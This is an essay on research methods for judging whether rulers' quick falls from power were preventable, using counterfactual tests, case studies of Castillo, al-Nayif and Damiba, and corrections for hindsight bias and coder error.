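People should judge the first file because they are less likely than a large language model to have already come across the outcome. Few students have heard of Christophe Soglo, who led Dahomey, now Benin, for three months after a coup in 1963, but a model's training data may well include how his rule ended. Models can help search the archives for plotters' statements, and can serve as extra coders once the second file has revealed the ending.

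## Testing the codes on three cases with counterfactuals

To code a fall as a mistake, coders have to name a better course and estimate how much it would have lowered the ruler's chance of removal. Both steps rest on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had one thing been different, which archives cannot confirm. Political scientists have developed rules for telling sound counterfactuals from convenient ones. This section tests those rules and the five codes on three rulers who lost office quickly: Pedro Castillo of Peru, Abd al-Razzaq al-Nayif of Iraq and Paul-Henri Damiba of Burkina Faso.

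### What makes a counterfactual sound

*Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science* (Fearon, 1991) discusses political scientist Alfred Stepan's explanation of the 1964 military coup against Brazil's president, João Goulart. Goulart had lost allies in the army and the middle class by proposing major reforms and turning to the left for support. Twelve days later, his opponents still lacked a coalition strong enough to overthrow him. Then sailors and low-ranking officers mutinied, Goulart was lenient with them, and senior officers who saw a threat to military discipline backed a coup. Stepan's account suggests that other choices might have prevented it.

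Fearon thinks this argument is incomplete because Stepan doesn't work out what would have happened if Goulart had stayed with his divided and indecisive allies. If no civilian could have governed in that stalemate, Goulart's choices mattered less than the stalemate did. So Stepan gives reasons to think q was lower than p but doesn't show how much lower.

*Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis* (Levy 2015) sets out a fuller list of tests, building on rules by Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin. The alternative has to be precise. "Goulart should have let the navy punish the mutineers" is specific enough to judge, unlike "Goulart should have managed the navy better." But each further detail makes the alternative less likely, so Levy recommends a moderate amount of detail.

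The alternative must also have been feasible at the time and require few changes to earlier history. Fearon expects single decisions to pass this test more often than large conditions such as nationalism, because records often show a leader weighing several options. For example, Goulart could have sided with his admirals that week, but giving him a loyal army would mean changing years of Brazilian history. Treisman dropped about 7% of his supposed mistakes under this test.

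Read strictly, this test would exclude many mistakes of information. Levy treats an option that a leader missed by accident, say because a message was lost, as a small change to history, but he doesn't extend this to an option that the leader rejected because he thought its drawbacks outweighed its benefits. For the preventable share, however, the relevant change is the benchmark adviser correcting the ruler's false belief. That change is small if the facts were available and the ruler listened to the people around him, but large if he had already jailed everyone who disagreed with him.

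A counterfactual that changes the ruler's choice must not require changing something else that affected the outcome. Fearon calls this cotenability, a term he takes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. If Goulart had punished the mutineers, he would probably have lost support among sailors and on the left, so a coder cannot assume that he would have kept that support and also won over the officers.

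A counterfactual should link the choice to the outcome through a pattern that holds in other cases. Stepan's argument assumes that plotters wait until they expect enough support or too little resistance to stop them. Levy concedes that this field has few established laws, and accepts narrower patterns if they can be tested on real cases.

The outcome should also follow soon after the choice, because every further step is another chance for the prediction to go wrong. Suppose a ruler avoids one blunder but must then get through four crises within the window, with a 0.8 chance of surviving each. His chance of surviving all four is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so q is about 0.59. A coder who considered only the first crisis would put q at 0.2.

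Researchers most often skip the step of letting the ruler's rivals respond to the changed move. Levy calls later developments that push history back onto its old course "redirecting counterfactuals." Some of these need no planning. After the Vietcong attacked an American base at Pleiku in 1965 and the United States escalated the war, the presidential adviser McGeorge Bundy compared such attacks to streetcars, because another would come along.

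Others come from opponents who can anticipate what will happen. Richard Ned Lebow argues that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived in 1914, Russia's growing strength would have forced Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917, making war much less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have foreseen this and had a strong reason to fight before then. The general in the earlier invented example struck while he still could for the same reason.

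Treisman draws his principles from this literature, but none of them covers how rivals would respond. He argues that a better choice lowers the chance of democratisation at the moment the ruler makes it. That lower chance should already allow for opponents' responses, but a coder who doesn't consider them will probably set it too low.

### Pedro Castillo, Peru, 2022

Castillo, a former schoolteacher, became president in July 2021 without a majority in Congress. Peru's constitution lets Congress remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity" if 87 of its 130 members agree. His opponents tried three times within 17 months:

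| Date | Purpose of the vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Open proceedings (52 needed) | 46 | 76 | 4 |
| Mid-March 2022 | Open proceedings | 76 | 41 | 1 |
| Late March 2022 | Remove him (87 needed) | 55 | 54 | 19 |
| 1 December 2022 | Open proceedings | 73 | 32 | 6 |
| 7 December 2022 | Remove him, after his speech | 101 | 6 | 10 |

On 1 December, Peru's Congress scheduled the third removal vote for 3 p.m. on 7 December, according to its official record (2022). A few hours before the vote, Castillo announced on television that he was dissolving Congress, ruling by decree and imposing a curfew. The head of the army and four ministers resigned, according to PBS's *Peru's president dissolves Congress, lawmakers votes to replace him with VP*. In a newspaper column, Ricardo Uceda recounts the police chief's story that Castillo telephoned the chief and told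 him to clear the Congress building and detain the attorney general. The chief and his commanders decided not to obey. Congress met anyway and removed Castillo, and his own security detail arrested him. LatinNews' *Castillo impeached and arrested after attempted self-coup backfires* (2022) points out that President Alberto Fujimori had sent a tank to Congress during his self-coup 30 years earlier, whereas Castillo had no military or institutional support.

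The suspected mistake is Castillo's attempt to dissolve Congress, and the alternative is to face the impeachment vote. This alternative requires changing almost nothing else, since he had already chosen it in public. BNN Bloomberg's *Peru leader rules out Congress shutdown before impeachment vote* appeared only days earlier. He had no quick legal way to close Congress, because the constitution allowed it only after members had refused confidence in two cabinets, and they had refused it to one at most. A coder can't use a successful self-coup as the alternative either, because commanders refused to support one, and changing their minds would mean changing much more than one decision.

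#### The vote he never faced

The 101 votes are weak evidence of how the vote would have gone without the speech. According to the debate record of Peru's Congress, the resolution that members passed that afternoon cited the attempted dissolution as a ground for removing him. At least 28 of the 101 had not voted to open proceedings six days earlier.

The earlier votes are a better guide. His opponents had 73 votes on 1 December and needed 14 more, which could have come from among the six members who abstained, the 19 who did not vote and the 32 who voted against. But in March they had begun with 76 votes and lost 21 by the final vote. PBS reported that it was unclear whether they had the 87 votes they needed. A reasonable coder could put the chance of removal on 7 December, without the speech, anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5.

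#### What his opponents would have done next

Castillo's term ran until July 2026, and his opponents could have called another vote at any time. After the first attempt failed, the political scientist Paula Távara told OnCubaNews, in *Fracasa maniobra para destituir al presidente peruano Pedro Castillo*, that the contest was a marathon and that more attempts would follow. Prosecutors had also opened another route to removing him in October 2022, when they filed a constitutional complaint accusing him of leading a criminal organisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Peruvian president dissolves country's Congress only hours before impeachment vote*.

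The cases of other Peruvian presidents suggest that surviving one removal vote did not keep a president in office much longer. Pedro Pablo Kuczynski survived a vote in December 2017 and resigned three months later, just before another. Martín Vizcarra survived one in September 2020 and lost the next in November. Barrenechea and Vergara (2023), in *Peru*, count seven presidents in seven years, although this includes an interim president who handed over on schedule. Castillo's successor, Dina Boluarte, lasted nearly three years before Congress removed her unanimously in October 2025 (Democratic Erosion, 2025).

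On the other hand, Castillo had already defeated two attempts to remove him, and a divided opposition might have kept failing to find 87 votes. If he had survived on 7 December, his chance of being removed in the remaining three and a half years might have been 0.4 to 0.7. These are rough judgements for illustration, like all the values of p and q for the three rulers. Combining the two lower figures gives q = 1 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52, and the two higher ones give q = 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.85.

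The value of p is easier to judge. It should describe Castillo's own circumstances, and he had neither the army nor the police behind him, so a range of 0.9 to 0.99 seems fair. His risk would look fairly low from the base rate alone, since most self-coups by elected leaders succeed. At 0.95, his fall was between 11% and 45% preventable. If the window had closed at the end of December 2022, the figures would have been 47% and 79%, because the later votes would not have counted.

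#### Coding the case

A coder who believes the lower figure for q would choose "mistake", because facing the vote would clearly have lowered the risk. None of the codes would fit for a coder who believes the higher figure. The case was not a commitment failure, because there is no sign of a bargain that both sides wanted and neither could trust. Castillo's opponents mostly wanted him gone. No outside shock decided it, and the speech was hardly a sound gamble. Fearon wonders whether Goulart's position was impossible whatever he did, and none of the five codes covers a fall of that kind. A pilot round that included Castillo would give the researcher good reason to add a sixth code, perhaps "outmatched", for rulers whose opponents were strong enough to remove them and had no interest in a deal.

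Castillo's case also shows a problem with the definition of the preventable share. If he had faced the vote and lost, he would have been an ordinary impeached president, because he would never have tried to escape the limits on his power. Read literally, the definition makes his failed consolidation 100% preventable, along with every other failed self-coup, since the leader could always have chosen not to attempt it. The share is informative only if q covers any removal against the ruler's will.

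Archigos ends in 2015, but even if it ran later, it would not list him as a failure, because it would code his impeachment as a regular exit. He belongs in the lists of self-coups that include failed attempts and cover 2022.

The evidence may also improve. A court sentenced Castillo to 11 years, 5 months and 15 days in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion, and in October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear his appeal, according to Gestión's *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena* (2026). In November, The Rio Times' *Peru Court Reportedly May Void Coup Verdict* (2026) relayed a press report that the court might void the verdict, although it had not ruled. The coding depends on what Castillo knew about the army's intentions before he spoke, not on whether his conduct was a crime. Trial testimony could help establish what he knew, but witnesses have their own interests.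 A police chief, for example, gains credit by saying he refused an illegal order.

### Abd al-Razzaq al-Nayif, Iraq, 1968

On 17 July 1968 army officers and members of the Baath party overthrew Iraq's president, Abdul Rahman Arif. The Baathists needed help from officers outside the party who controlled access to the palace, including al-Nayif, the deputy head of military intelligence, and his ally Ibrahim al-Daud, the commander of the Republican Guard. Ahmed Hassan al-Bakr, the leading Baathist officer, became president, while al-Nayif became prime minister and al-Daud defence minister.

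The partnership lasted 13 days. On 30 July, while al-Daud was visiting Iraqi troops in Jordan, al-Nayif went to lunch with al-Bakr at the presidential palace. Saddam Hussein and other armed Baathists arrested him there and put him on a plane out of the country. Al-Daud lost his post too.

Al-Nayif's obvious blunder was going to lunch in a building that his rivals controlled while his main ally, al-Daud, was abroad. He could have stayed away, or al-Daud could have postponed his trip. Either change is precise, feasible and tiny, and comes within hours or days of the outcome, so by most of the rules this is an excellent counterfactual.

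It looks much weaker once the Baathists respond. They still held the presidency and had armoured units near the capital. Sadun Ghaydan, who commanded the Republican Guard's tanks, had sided with them, so al-Nayif could not count even on the force his ally had led. According to Baathist accounts, the party had accepted him only as a temporary partner and had decided before the coup to get rid of him. The winners may have made up or exaggerated this foresight afterwards, but al-Bakr's later conduct makes it believable. He later pushed out al-Tikriti and Ammash, fellow plotters from his own party, so he is unlikely to have spared an outsider who knew how to run a plot.

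Al-Nayif might have lasted weeks or months longer, perhaps long enough to try to remove the Baathists himself, but that makes little difference to q over a five-year window. A range of 0.8 to 0.9 for q seems reasonable. With p at about 0.95, his fall was between 5% and 16% preventable. A coder who wanted a higher figure would have to go back further, for example to the original decision to share power with the Baathists. But if al-Nayif had refused them, the 17 July coup might not have happened, and he might never have become prime minister.

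It is easy to argue for "commitment failure", because each side commanded people who could overthrow the other and neither could make a promise the other had reason to believe. If al-Nayif had given up his allies in the army to reassure the Baathists, he would have had no way to hold them to their side of the bargain. A coder who thinks the lunch noticeably hastened al-Nayif's fall, and that he would otherwise have had some chance of gaining the upper hand, would choose "both".

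The case may not meet the strict definition of a commitment problem, though, which requires a deal that both sides would prefer to a fight. The Baathists removed al-Nayif without firing a shot. If they expected it to be that easy, they had little to lose by fighting and so little to gain from a deal. In that case, al-Nayif may have been outmatched, as Castillo perhaps was. To decide, coders would need to know whether the Baathists feared that al-Nayif would strike first, which a private letter or diary from those 13 days might show.

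#### A ruler who may not appear on any list

Al-Bakr was president from the first day, so a dataset that names one leader per country should show him ruling from July 1968 until Hussein replaced him in 1979. On such a list, the events of 30 July are part of a successful consolidation. Al-Nayif counts as a failed ruler only if the researcher treats him as head of government or as joint leader of the new regime. The minimum length of rule would not exclude him, since he held office for 13 days and Sudduth and Bell require one week.

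Good histories can omit him as well. Goldring and Matthews open their study of purges after coups with a summary of the 1968 coup. In that summary, al-Bakr becomes president and prime minister, and al-Tikriti becomes defence minister. This was the arrangement only after 30 July. For the first 13 days, al-Nayif was prime minister and al-Daud was defence minister.

Whether a list of coups records 30 July as a second event depends on whether its compilers count a prime minister as the executive when the president belongs to the other faction. If the researcher leaves out partners who lost the first struggle after a coup, the list will have too few of the falls that look hardest to prevent, and the estimated preventable share will be too high.

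### Paul-Henri Damiba, Burkina Faso, 2022

Damiba, a lieutenant colonel, overthrew President Roch Marc Christian Kaboré on 24 January 2022. Soldiers blamed Kaboré for heavy losses against Islamist insurgents, and Damiba promised to do better. In April he asked the public to give him about five months to show results. By June, the government controlled only 60% of the country, according to a West African mediator. On 12 September Damiba dismissed his defence minister and took the post himself. On 26 September insurgents ambushed a supply convoy bound for the besieged town of Djibo and killed dozens of people, most of them soldiers.

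Four days later Captain Ibrahim Traoré, an artillery officer who had supported the January coup, announced that he had removed Damiba. For two days Damiba refused to go and warned of a war between soldiers. He resigned on 2 October and left for Togo after religious and community leaders negotiated terms. He had held power for a little over eight months, so his case clearly meets the definition of a failed consolidation.

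#### Three explanations

Traoré's group said on television that it had urged Damiba to concentrate on security and reorganise the army, but that he had kept the military structure under which Kaboré had fallen. If this is true, Damiba's fall fits "mistake" well, since the plotters had asked for something that he could perhaps have given. But the claim is self-serving, and critics also pointed to choices unconnected with the army, such as inviting the exiled former president Blaise Compaoré back in July, which angered many people who had helped drive him out in 2014.

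The insurgency is another possible explanation. Kaboré had lost power over the same grievance eight months earlier, and the officers who replaced him inherited the same war, shortages and angry soldiers. One bad ambush might have set off a mutiny against any ruler in Ouagadougou. But a coder could not enter "shock or luck" just because of the convoy attack. Such attacks had been happening for years, so another was predictable even if its date was not. To justify that code, the coder would have to argue that no feasible strategy could have protected Damiba from the next one.

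Damiba and the younger officers may also have been unable to trust each other. The captains had helped put him in power and still had troops and weapons. Damiba had just taken personal control of the defence ministry, and reorganising the army would have let him move them to posts where they could not threaten him. The officers' statement was mostly about the war and did not suggest that they feared for their posts, but few plotters would admit to that fear. Transfer orders from September, or messages among the captains before the ambush, would be much stronger evidence.

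#### Accepting the officers' plan

Suppose Damiba had accepted the captains' plan for the army in early September. This change is precise, close in time and apparently within his authority, but it might not have prevented a coup. Senior officers who lost commands to younger men might have staged their own. The insurgents would have gone on attacking convoys, and, as in Bundy's remark about streetcars, another trigger would have come along. If the reorganised army had kept losing, the captains would have had more troops under their control when they next became impatient.

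Research on coups does not settle how long Damiba might have lasted. Goldring and Matthews cite a finding by John Londregan and Keith Poole that one successful coup raises the chance of another for up to six years, but Sudduth found that rulers who come in by coup are safer at first. Goemans's estimates of a 21% to 33% risk over five years for irregular entrants assume peace. Damiba was losing a war, so he would probably have faced a higher risk even on his best course.

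A coder who believes the officers' account might put p at 0.9, because Damiba had lost the soldiers he depended on, and q at 0.4. That makes his fall 56% preventable. A coder who blames the war might put p at 0.7, because Damiba held out for two days, and q at 0.6, because the next defeat would have brought another crisis. That makes his fall only 14% preventable.

Most leader-exit datasets stop too early to include Damiba, but the coup lists from Powell and Thyne and from the Cline Center are recent enough to cover both his takeover and his removal.

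### How far two careful readers could differ

Suppose one reader is consistently generous about what a better choice could have achieved and another consistently sceptical. Both accept the same dates, votes and quotations and follow the rules for counterfactuals.

| Ruler | Reader | Code | p | q | Preventable part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castillo | Generous | Mistake | 0.95 | 0.52 | 45% |
| Castillo | Sceptical | None fits | 0.95 | 0.85 | 11% |
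| Al-Nayif | Generous | Both | 0.95 | 0.80 | 16% |
| Al-Nayif | Sceptical | Commitment failure | 0.95 | 0.90 | 5% |
| Damiba | Generous | Mistake | 0.90 | 0.40 | 56% |
| Damiba | Sceptical | Cannot tell | 0.70 | 0.60 | 14% |

The generous reader's average is 39% and the sceptical reader's is 10%, and they choose different codes for every ruler. Yet both believe that all three rulers made a choice that raised their risk. Under the loosest rule, which counts any such choice, both would therefore report a preventable share of 100%, hiding the fourfold difference between their estimates. If they counted only falls that were more likely than not preventable, the generous reader would report one in three and the sceptical reader none.

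The three cases show where the readers' disagreement comes from, at least for Castillo, because his q has two separate parts. If both readers put the chance of a later removal at 0.55 but still disagreed about the vote on 7 December, their estimates would be 33% and 18%, a gap of about 14 points instead of 34. If they instead agreed on 0.35 for the vote and kept their different views of the later years, the gap would be about 21 points. The readers' views on the three and a half years after the vote therefore affect the answer more than their views on whether the opposition had 87 votes that day, which is where journalists and historians naturally concentrate. The three cases were chosen because they were interesting, so they can't show how common each kind of fall is.

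Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, found something similar when they quantified a different historical argument. They interviewed 15 experts on relations between the United States and China and sorted expert opinion into four schools. They then estimated how each school's forecasts would change if four past events had gone differently, for example if the United States had pressed Taiwan more consistently to strengthen its defences. Even for the school most worried about China, the estimated chance of China lashing out militarily within ten years would have fallen only from 39% to 32%.

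Most of the supposed turning points mattered less than the argument about them implied. The researchers estimated these probabilities themselves from what experts had said and written, so they may have misread some of them, and they call the work a pilot. Still, the exercise shows that writing the numbers down is useful, because two people who disagree fiercely about whether a decision was foolish may find that they expect about the same result from the alternative.

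Scoblic and colleagues also discuss the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people asked to imagine how things might have gone differently tend to change whatever was abnormal. Castillo's speech and al-Nayif's lunch stand out as abnormal. Damiba's mistake, if he made one, was a slow failure to change how the army worked, which is harder to picture. Coders may therefore overrate dramatic last-minute errors and underrate dull ones that built up over months.

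Levy recommends testing rival counterfactuals by the same rules. The two readers could exchange their accounts of what would have happened next and look for evidence against each other's. For Castillo, they would try to find out how the members who abstained or stayed away on 1 December had intended to vote, and whether his opponents had plans for a fourth attempt. For Damiba, they would try to find out what the captains were saying to each other before the ambush. More research on al-Nayif would change the average very little, because even the generous reader thinks he was probably doomed.

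## Comparing with rulers who survived and correcting for hindsight

Castillo, al-Nayif and Damiba each made a choice that raised the risk of removal, and even the sceptical reader agreed. But such choices don't explain much if rulers who kept power made them just as often. Gaafar Nimeiry of Sudan dismissed three early allies, one of whom launched a coup, and he kept power because the coup failed. If it had succeeded, historians would probably blame the dismissals for his fall.

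A study of failures alone can't show how much difference blunders make. Treisman's 74% figure has this limit because every regime he studied gave way. To estimate the preventable share across a group of cases, a researcher needs files on both failures and survivors, and coders must apply the same rules to both.

### Two hundred new rulers

In this invented example, 200 people seize power. Within five years, 100 lose it against their will and 100 do not. Coders look for a serious mistake in each ruler's file and find one for 60 of the rulers who fell and 42 of the survivors.

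| | Fell | Survived | Total | Risk of falling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious mistake | 60 | 42 | 102 | 59% |
| No serious mistake | 40 | 58 | 98 | 41% |
| All rulers | 100 | 100 | 200 | 50% |

Someone who read only the files of fallen rulers would report that mistakes explain 60% of the failures. But 41% of the rulers without a serious mistake fell too. If those who blundered had run the same risk, the overall risk would have been 41% instead of 50%. The attributable share, the part of all removals that goes with the extra risk, is therefore

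(50 − 41)/50 = 18%

So about 18 of the 60 rulers who blundered and fell owe their fall to the mistake. The rest would have fallen anyway.

The attributable share only approximates the preventable share. The preventable share would be higher than 18% if a benchmark adviser, by taking the best course rather than just avoiding serious mistakes, might have pushed the risk below 41%. It would be lower than 18% if the 98 careful rulers had weaker enemies.

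The equal group sizes also affect the answer. Real removals are probably rarer than one in two, since Goemans's estimates for irregular entrants run from 21% to 33% over five years. If 250 of 1,000 rulers fall, and coders again find mistakes in 60% of the fallen and 42% of the survivors, the risk of falling is 32% with a mistake and 19% without, and the attributable share rises to 25%. A researcher who picks 100 rulers of each kind therefore needs to weight the survivors up to their real share.

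### When coders get it wrong

Coders sometimes miss a serious mistake and sometimes mark one that the ruler didn't make. Sensitivity is the proportion of rulers with a serious mistake whom coders mark, and specificity is the proportion of rulers without one whom they leave unmarked. If sensitivity is 0.9 and specificity is 0.7, coders miss one in ten of the rulers who made a serious mistake and wrongly mark three in ten of those who did not.

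Suppose half of the 100 fallen rulers really blundered. Coders would mark 45 of those 50 and wrongly mark 15 of the other 50, which makes the 60 in the table. Working backwards from what the coders reported gives

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected share of rulers who made a serious mistake is (0.60 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5 for the fallen and (0.42 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.2 for the survivors. With 100 rulers in each group, that is 50 fallen rulers and 20 survivors. Of the other 130 rulers, 50 fell, a risk of 38.5%. The risk for all 200 rulers is 50%, so the attributable share is (50 − 38.5)/50, or 23%.

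Correcting for false accusations raises the share, because coders who accuse blameless rulers equally often in both groups make the groups look more alike than they are.

Coders who know how each case ended are unlikely to make errors at the same rate for both groups. Suppose their specificity is 0.8 for the survivors, but hindsight lowers it to 0.6 for the rulers who fell. The true rates of serious mistakes are then (0.60 + 0.6 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.40 for the rulers who fell and (0.42 + 0.8 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.31 for the survivors. Of the 129 rulers without a serious mistake, 60 fell, a risk of 47%, so the attributable share is only 7%.

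Hindsight could also affect sensitivity, the share of actual errors that are detected. Trials and hostile memoirs expose the errors of a ruler who fell, while a survivor can keep his out of the archives for decades. If sensitivity is 0.95 for rulers who fell and 0.8 for survivors, the attributable share disappears.

| Assumed accuracy of the coders | Fallen rulers who really blundered | Survivors who really blundered | Attributable share |
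|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 60 | 42 | 18% |
| Sensitivity 0.9 and specificity 0.7 for both groups | 50 | 20 | 23% |
| Sensitivity 0.9 for both, specificity 0.6 for the fallen and 0.8 for survivors | 40 | 31 | 7% |
| Specificity as above, sensitivity 0.95 for the fallen and 0.8 for survivors | 36 | 37 | 0% |

All four rows start from the same counts of 60 and 42. These counts rule out some assumptions. For example, if specificity for survivors were 0.5, coders would accuse about 50 of them even if none had blundered, but they accused only 42. But a researcher can't tell which of the four rows is right without evidence about how people judge decisions once they know the result.

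### How knowing the ending changes a judgement

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff 2003, reprinted from 1975) describes the experiments that started this line of research. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war had four possible endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. One group did not learn the ending. Four other groups each read that a different ending had occurred, which was false for three of them. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the passage.

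Students who did not know the ending gave the British a 34% chance of winning, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57%. In six runs of the experiment using four different stories, reporting an ending made it seem more likely in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reporting an ending multiplied its odds more when it had seemed less likely beforehand. If coders behave the same way, they will misjudge surprising coups the most.

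The students' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they considered relevant. In the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed that the British had won rated the relevance of this fact 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Similarly, a diary remark about an offended colonel may seem trivial until the reader learns that the colonel staged a coup.

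Fischhoff then asked new students to answer as they would have if they had not known the ending. They still rated the reported ending 9.2 points more likely than students who had not been told it. When he asked others to guess the answers of students who did not know the ending, the difference was 8.7 points. Coders face the same task when they work out what the benchmark adviser would have recommended at the time.

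FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures among later attempts to repeat these experiments. Chen and colleagues found a clear effect among 890 people in 2021, with an average difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the "answer as if you did not know" experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference. Pooling all their comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12 standard deviations. The other failure, from 2024, may be the same experiment as Seda's, because the two summaries are so similar.

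Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that researchers have found the bias in a wide range of experiments and real settings. We can therefore be more confident that the bias exists than about how strong it is in short historical passages.

Hindsight of this kind can lower the preventable share as well as raise it. Ruler D in the earlier table had a 0.6 chance of falling (p), which the best course would have cut to 0.45 (q), so his fall was 25% preventable. If hindsight adds 10.8 points to the coder's estimate of p and doesn't change q, the figure rises to 36%. But a coder who comes to think the ruler was doomed whatever he did will raise q as well. Adding 10.8 points to both lowers the figure to 21%.

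Fischhoff also concedes that an ending can be evidence about what came before it. Someone who learns that the Gurkhas won has some reason to think they were stronger than the passage suggested. Similarly, if blunders cause falls, learning that a ruler fell is a reason to suspect that he blundered. But coders must not use that inference here, because the comparison is meant to test whether blunders and falls go together, and coders who assume a link will produce one in the data.

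### Judging the decision by its result

Hindsight bias affects how likely people think a result was, and the related outcome bias affects how they rate the decision that led to it. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), Aiyer, Kam and colleagues recruited 692 people online to repeat a 1988 experiment. Participants read about a physician who decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants who read that the operation had succeeded rated the decision 1.81 on average, and those who read that it had failed rated it 0.45. Even participants who said that results should not count showed the bias.

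Coders are likely to treat a sound gamble this way. The ruler who offered his general 30 made a good choice given the odds, even in the one case in ten where the general turned out to be strong.

Knowing the outcome also biases experts. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, prepared two versions of 21 anaesthesia cases, identical except that one ended in mild, reversible injury and the other in severe, permanent injury. Experienced anaesthetists were about 30% more likely to judge the care substandard when the injury was severe. Zwaan, Monteiro and Sherbino (2016), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked doctors to look for errors of reasoning in eight ambiguous cases, a task very close to looking for a ruler's mistakes. The doctors disagreed about which errors were present, and they reported twice as many when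 the outcome implied a wrong diagnosis.

The most useful numbers for the 200 rulers come from Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*. They gave 191 Dutch doctors four cases for which the quality of care had a rating in advance, from excellent to poor. Each doctor learned by chance that the patient had done well or badly, or learned nothing about the result. Here is how many called the care adequate:

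| Case and its rating in advance | After a bad result | No result given | After a good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good care | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below-average care | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor care | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In the fourth case, a headache with excellent care, the result made no significant difference.

The abdominal case resembles a test of specificity, because the care was good and any doctor who called it inadequate accused falsely. Specificity was 0.44 after a bad result and 0.88 after a good one, a much wider gap than between the 0.6 and 0.8 in the example. Coders with a specificity of 0.44 would accuse 56 of the 100 fallen rulers even if none had blundered, which is nearly the 60 they reported. With these two specificities and a sensitivity of 0.9, the formula gives 12 real blunderers among the fallen and 38 among the survivors, so mistakes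 would seem to protect rulers.

The chest-pain case resembles a test of sensitivity, because it measures how often doctors recognise inadequate care. After a bad outcome 95% of them did, compared with only 76% after a good one. Knowing the outcome was good made doctors less likely to notice poor decisions, just as knowing it was bad made people see faults in sound ones. People may likewise overlook the mistakes of a ruler who survived.

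These are single cases judged by doctors, so nobody should copy the numbers into a study of coups. But they show that a gap of 0.2 in specificity is not an extreme assumption.

### Measuring hindsight among the coders

Warning coders about hindsight is unlikely to help much. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* reports that warnings have had no discernible effect, although helping people reconstruct how things looked at the time might. That is a good reason to have coders start with the file of early documents rather than later histories, which already contain hindsight. Fischhoff quotes the historian Tawney's complaint that historians make the existing order seem inevitable by emphasizing the forces that won.

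Some coders will recognise the ruler or guess the ending, so the researcher should also measure how much hindsight is left. One way is to copy the design that Fischhoff and Caplan's team used. The researcher chooses obscure rulers and tells half of the coders that a ruler fell in his second year and the other half that he stayed for decades. Everyone reads the same file, so any difference in how often the two groups find a mistake must come from the ending they were told. Suppose coders find a mistake in 50% of the files when told the ruler fell and in 38% when told he survived. Then 12 of the 18 points between 60 and 42 could be hindsight. The researcher should tell the coders about the deception as soon as they finish.

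The researcher could measure coders' accuracy more directly by using invented rulers. Experienced historians could write files in which the ruler clearly blundered or clearly did not, as in the Dutch study's cases, and the researcher could count how often coders judge them correctly. But invented files are likely to be tidier than real ones, so coders will probably do better on them.

Including survivors also lets researchers check the coders' values of p. Half of the 200 rulers fell, so p should average about 0.5. If coders who have not seen the endings average 0.7, they are too pessimistic about new rulers in general. About nine in ten of the rulers they rated 0.9 should have fallen. The values of q cannot be checked this way, because nobody sees what would have happened under the course a ruler did not take.

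### What correction did to the count of preventable deaths

In Hayward and Hofer's 2001 review of hospital deaths, doctors judged 22.7% of the deaths preventable, but the final estimate was only 0.5%, partly because the researchers corrected for disagreement among the doctors.

When reviewers disagree, a few high ratings can make many deaths look preventable. Suppose ten doctors could review each of 100 deaths, and for every death nine of them would put the chance that better care would have saved the patient at 1%, while the tenth would put it at 60%. If only one doctor, chosen at random, reads each file, about ten deaths will look probably preventable, even though a full panel would rate all 100 the same. The full panel's average rating is 7% and its median is 1%. Which is closer to the truth depends on whether the tenth doctor has noticed something the others missed or is simply harsh.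 A study of rulers should report both the average and the median for every case rated by several coders.

The correction to the hospital figures did not remove hindsight, because the doctors read only about patients who had died and had no survivors for comparison. The 0.5% also counts only patients who would have lived for at least three more months. An article in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, APSF (2001), called that condition irrelevant to improving safety, because accidents are studied to fix their causes and protect the next patient. That is fair if the aim is to find errors, but the preventable share measures how many rulers would have lasted with better strategy, so its definition should include a condition on later survival.

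Estimates from other hospitals are no more stable. Kobewka and colleagues cite published estimates from 6% to 27% of all deaths. *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a study of patients who died in hospital, may explain part of the spread. Reviewers who examined the same records twice agreed well on whether treatment had harmed the patient, but only fairly on whether the harm was preventable. They also found more harmful events on the second reading. Historians have usually read far more about famous downfalls than about quiet successes, so it would be sensible to use files of equal length for fallen rulers and survivors.

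### Rulers who were in trouble already

Even perfect coders could find a misleading gap in blunders between rulers who fell and rulers who survived. A ruler with mutinous troops and an empty treasury has to make many hard decisions quickly, so he may blunder more often than a ruler in a comfortable position. He is also more likely to fall whatever he does. This confounding would make blunders correlate with falls without causing many of them.

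Suppose that 100 of the 200 rulers started in a weak position and 100 in a strong one, and ignore coding errors for the moment:

| Starting position | Fell after a serious mistake | Fell without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50 of 70 (71%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Strong | 10 of 32 (31%) | 20 of 68 (29%) |

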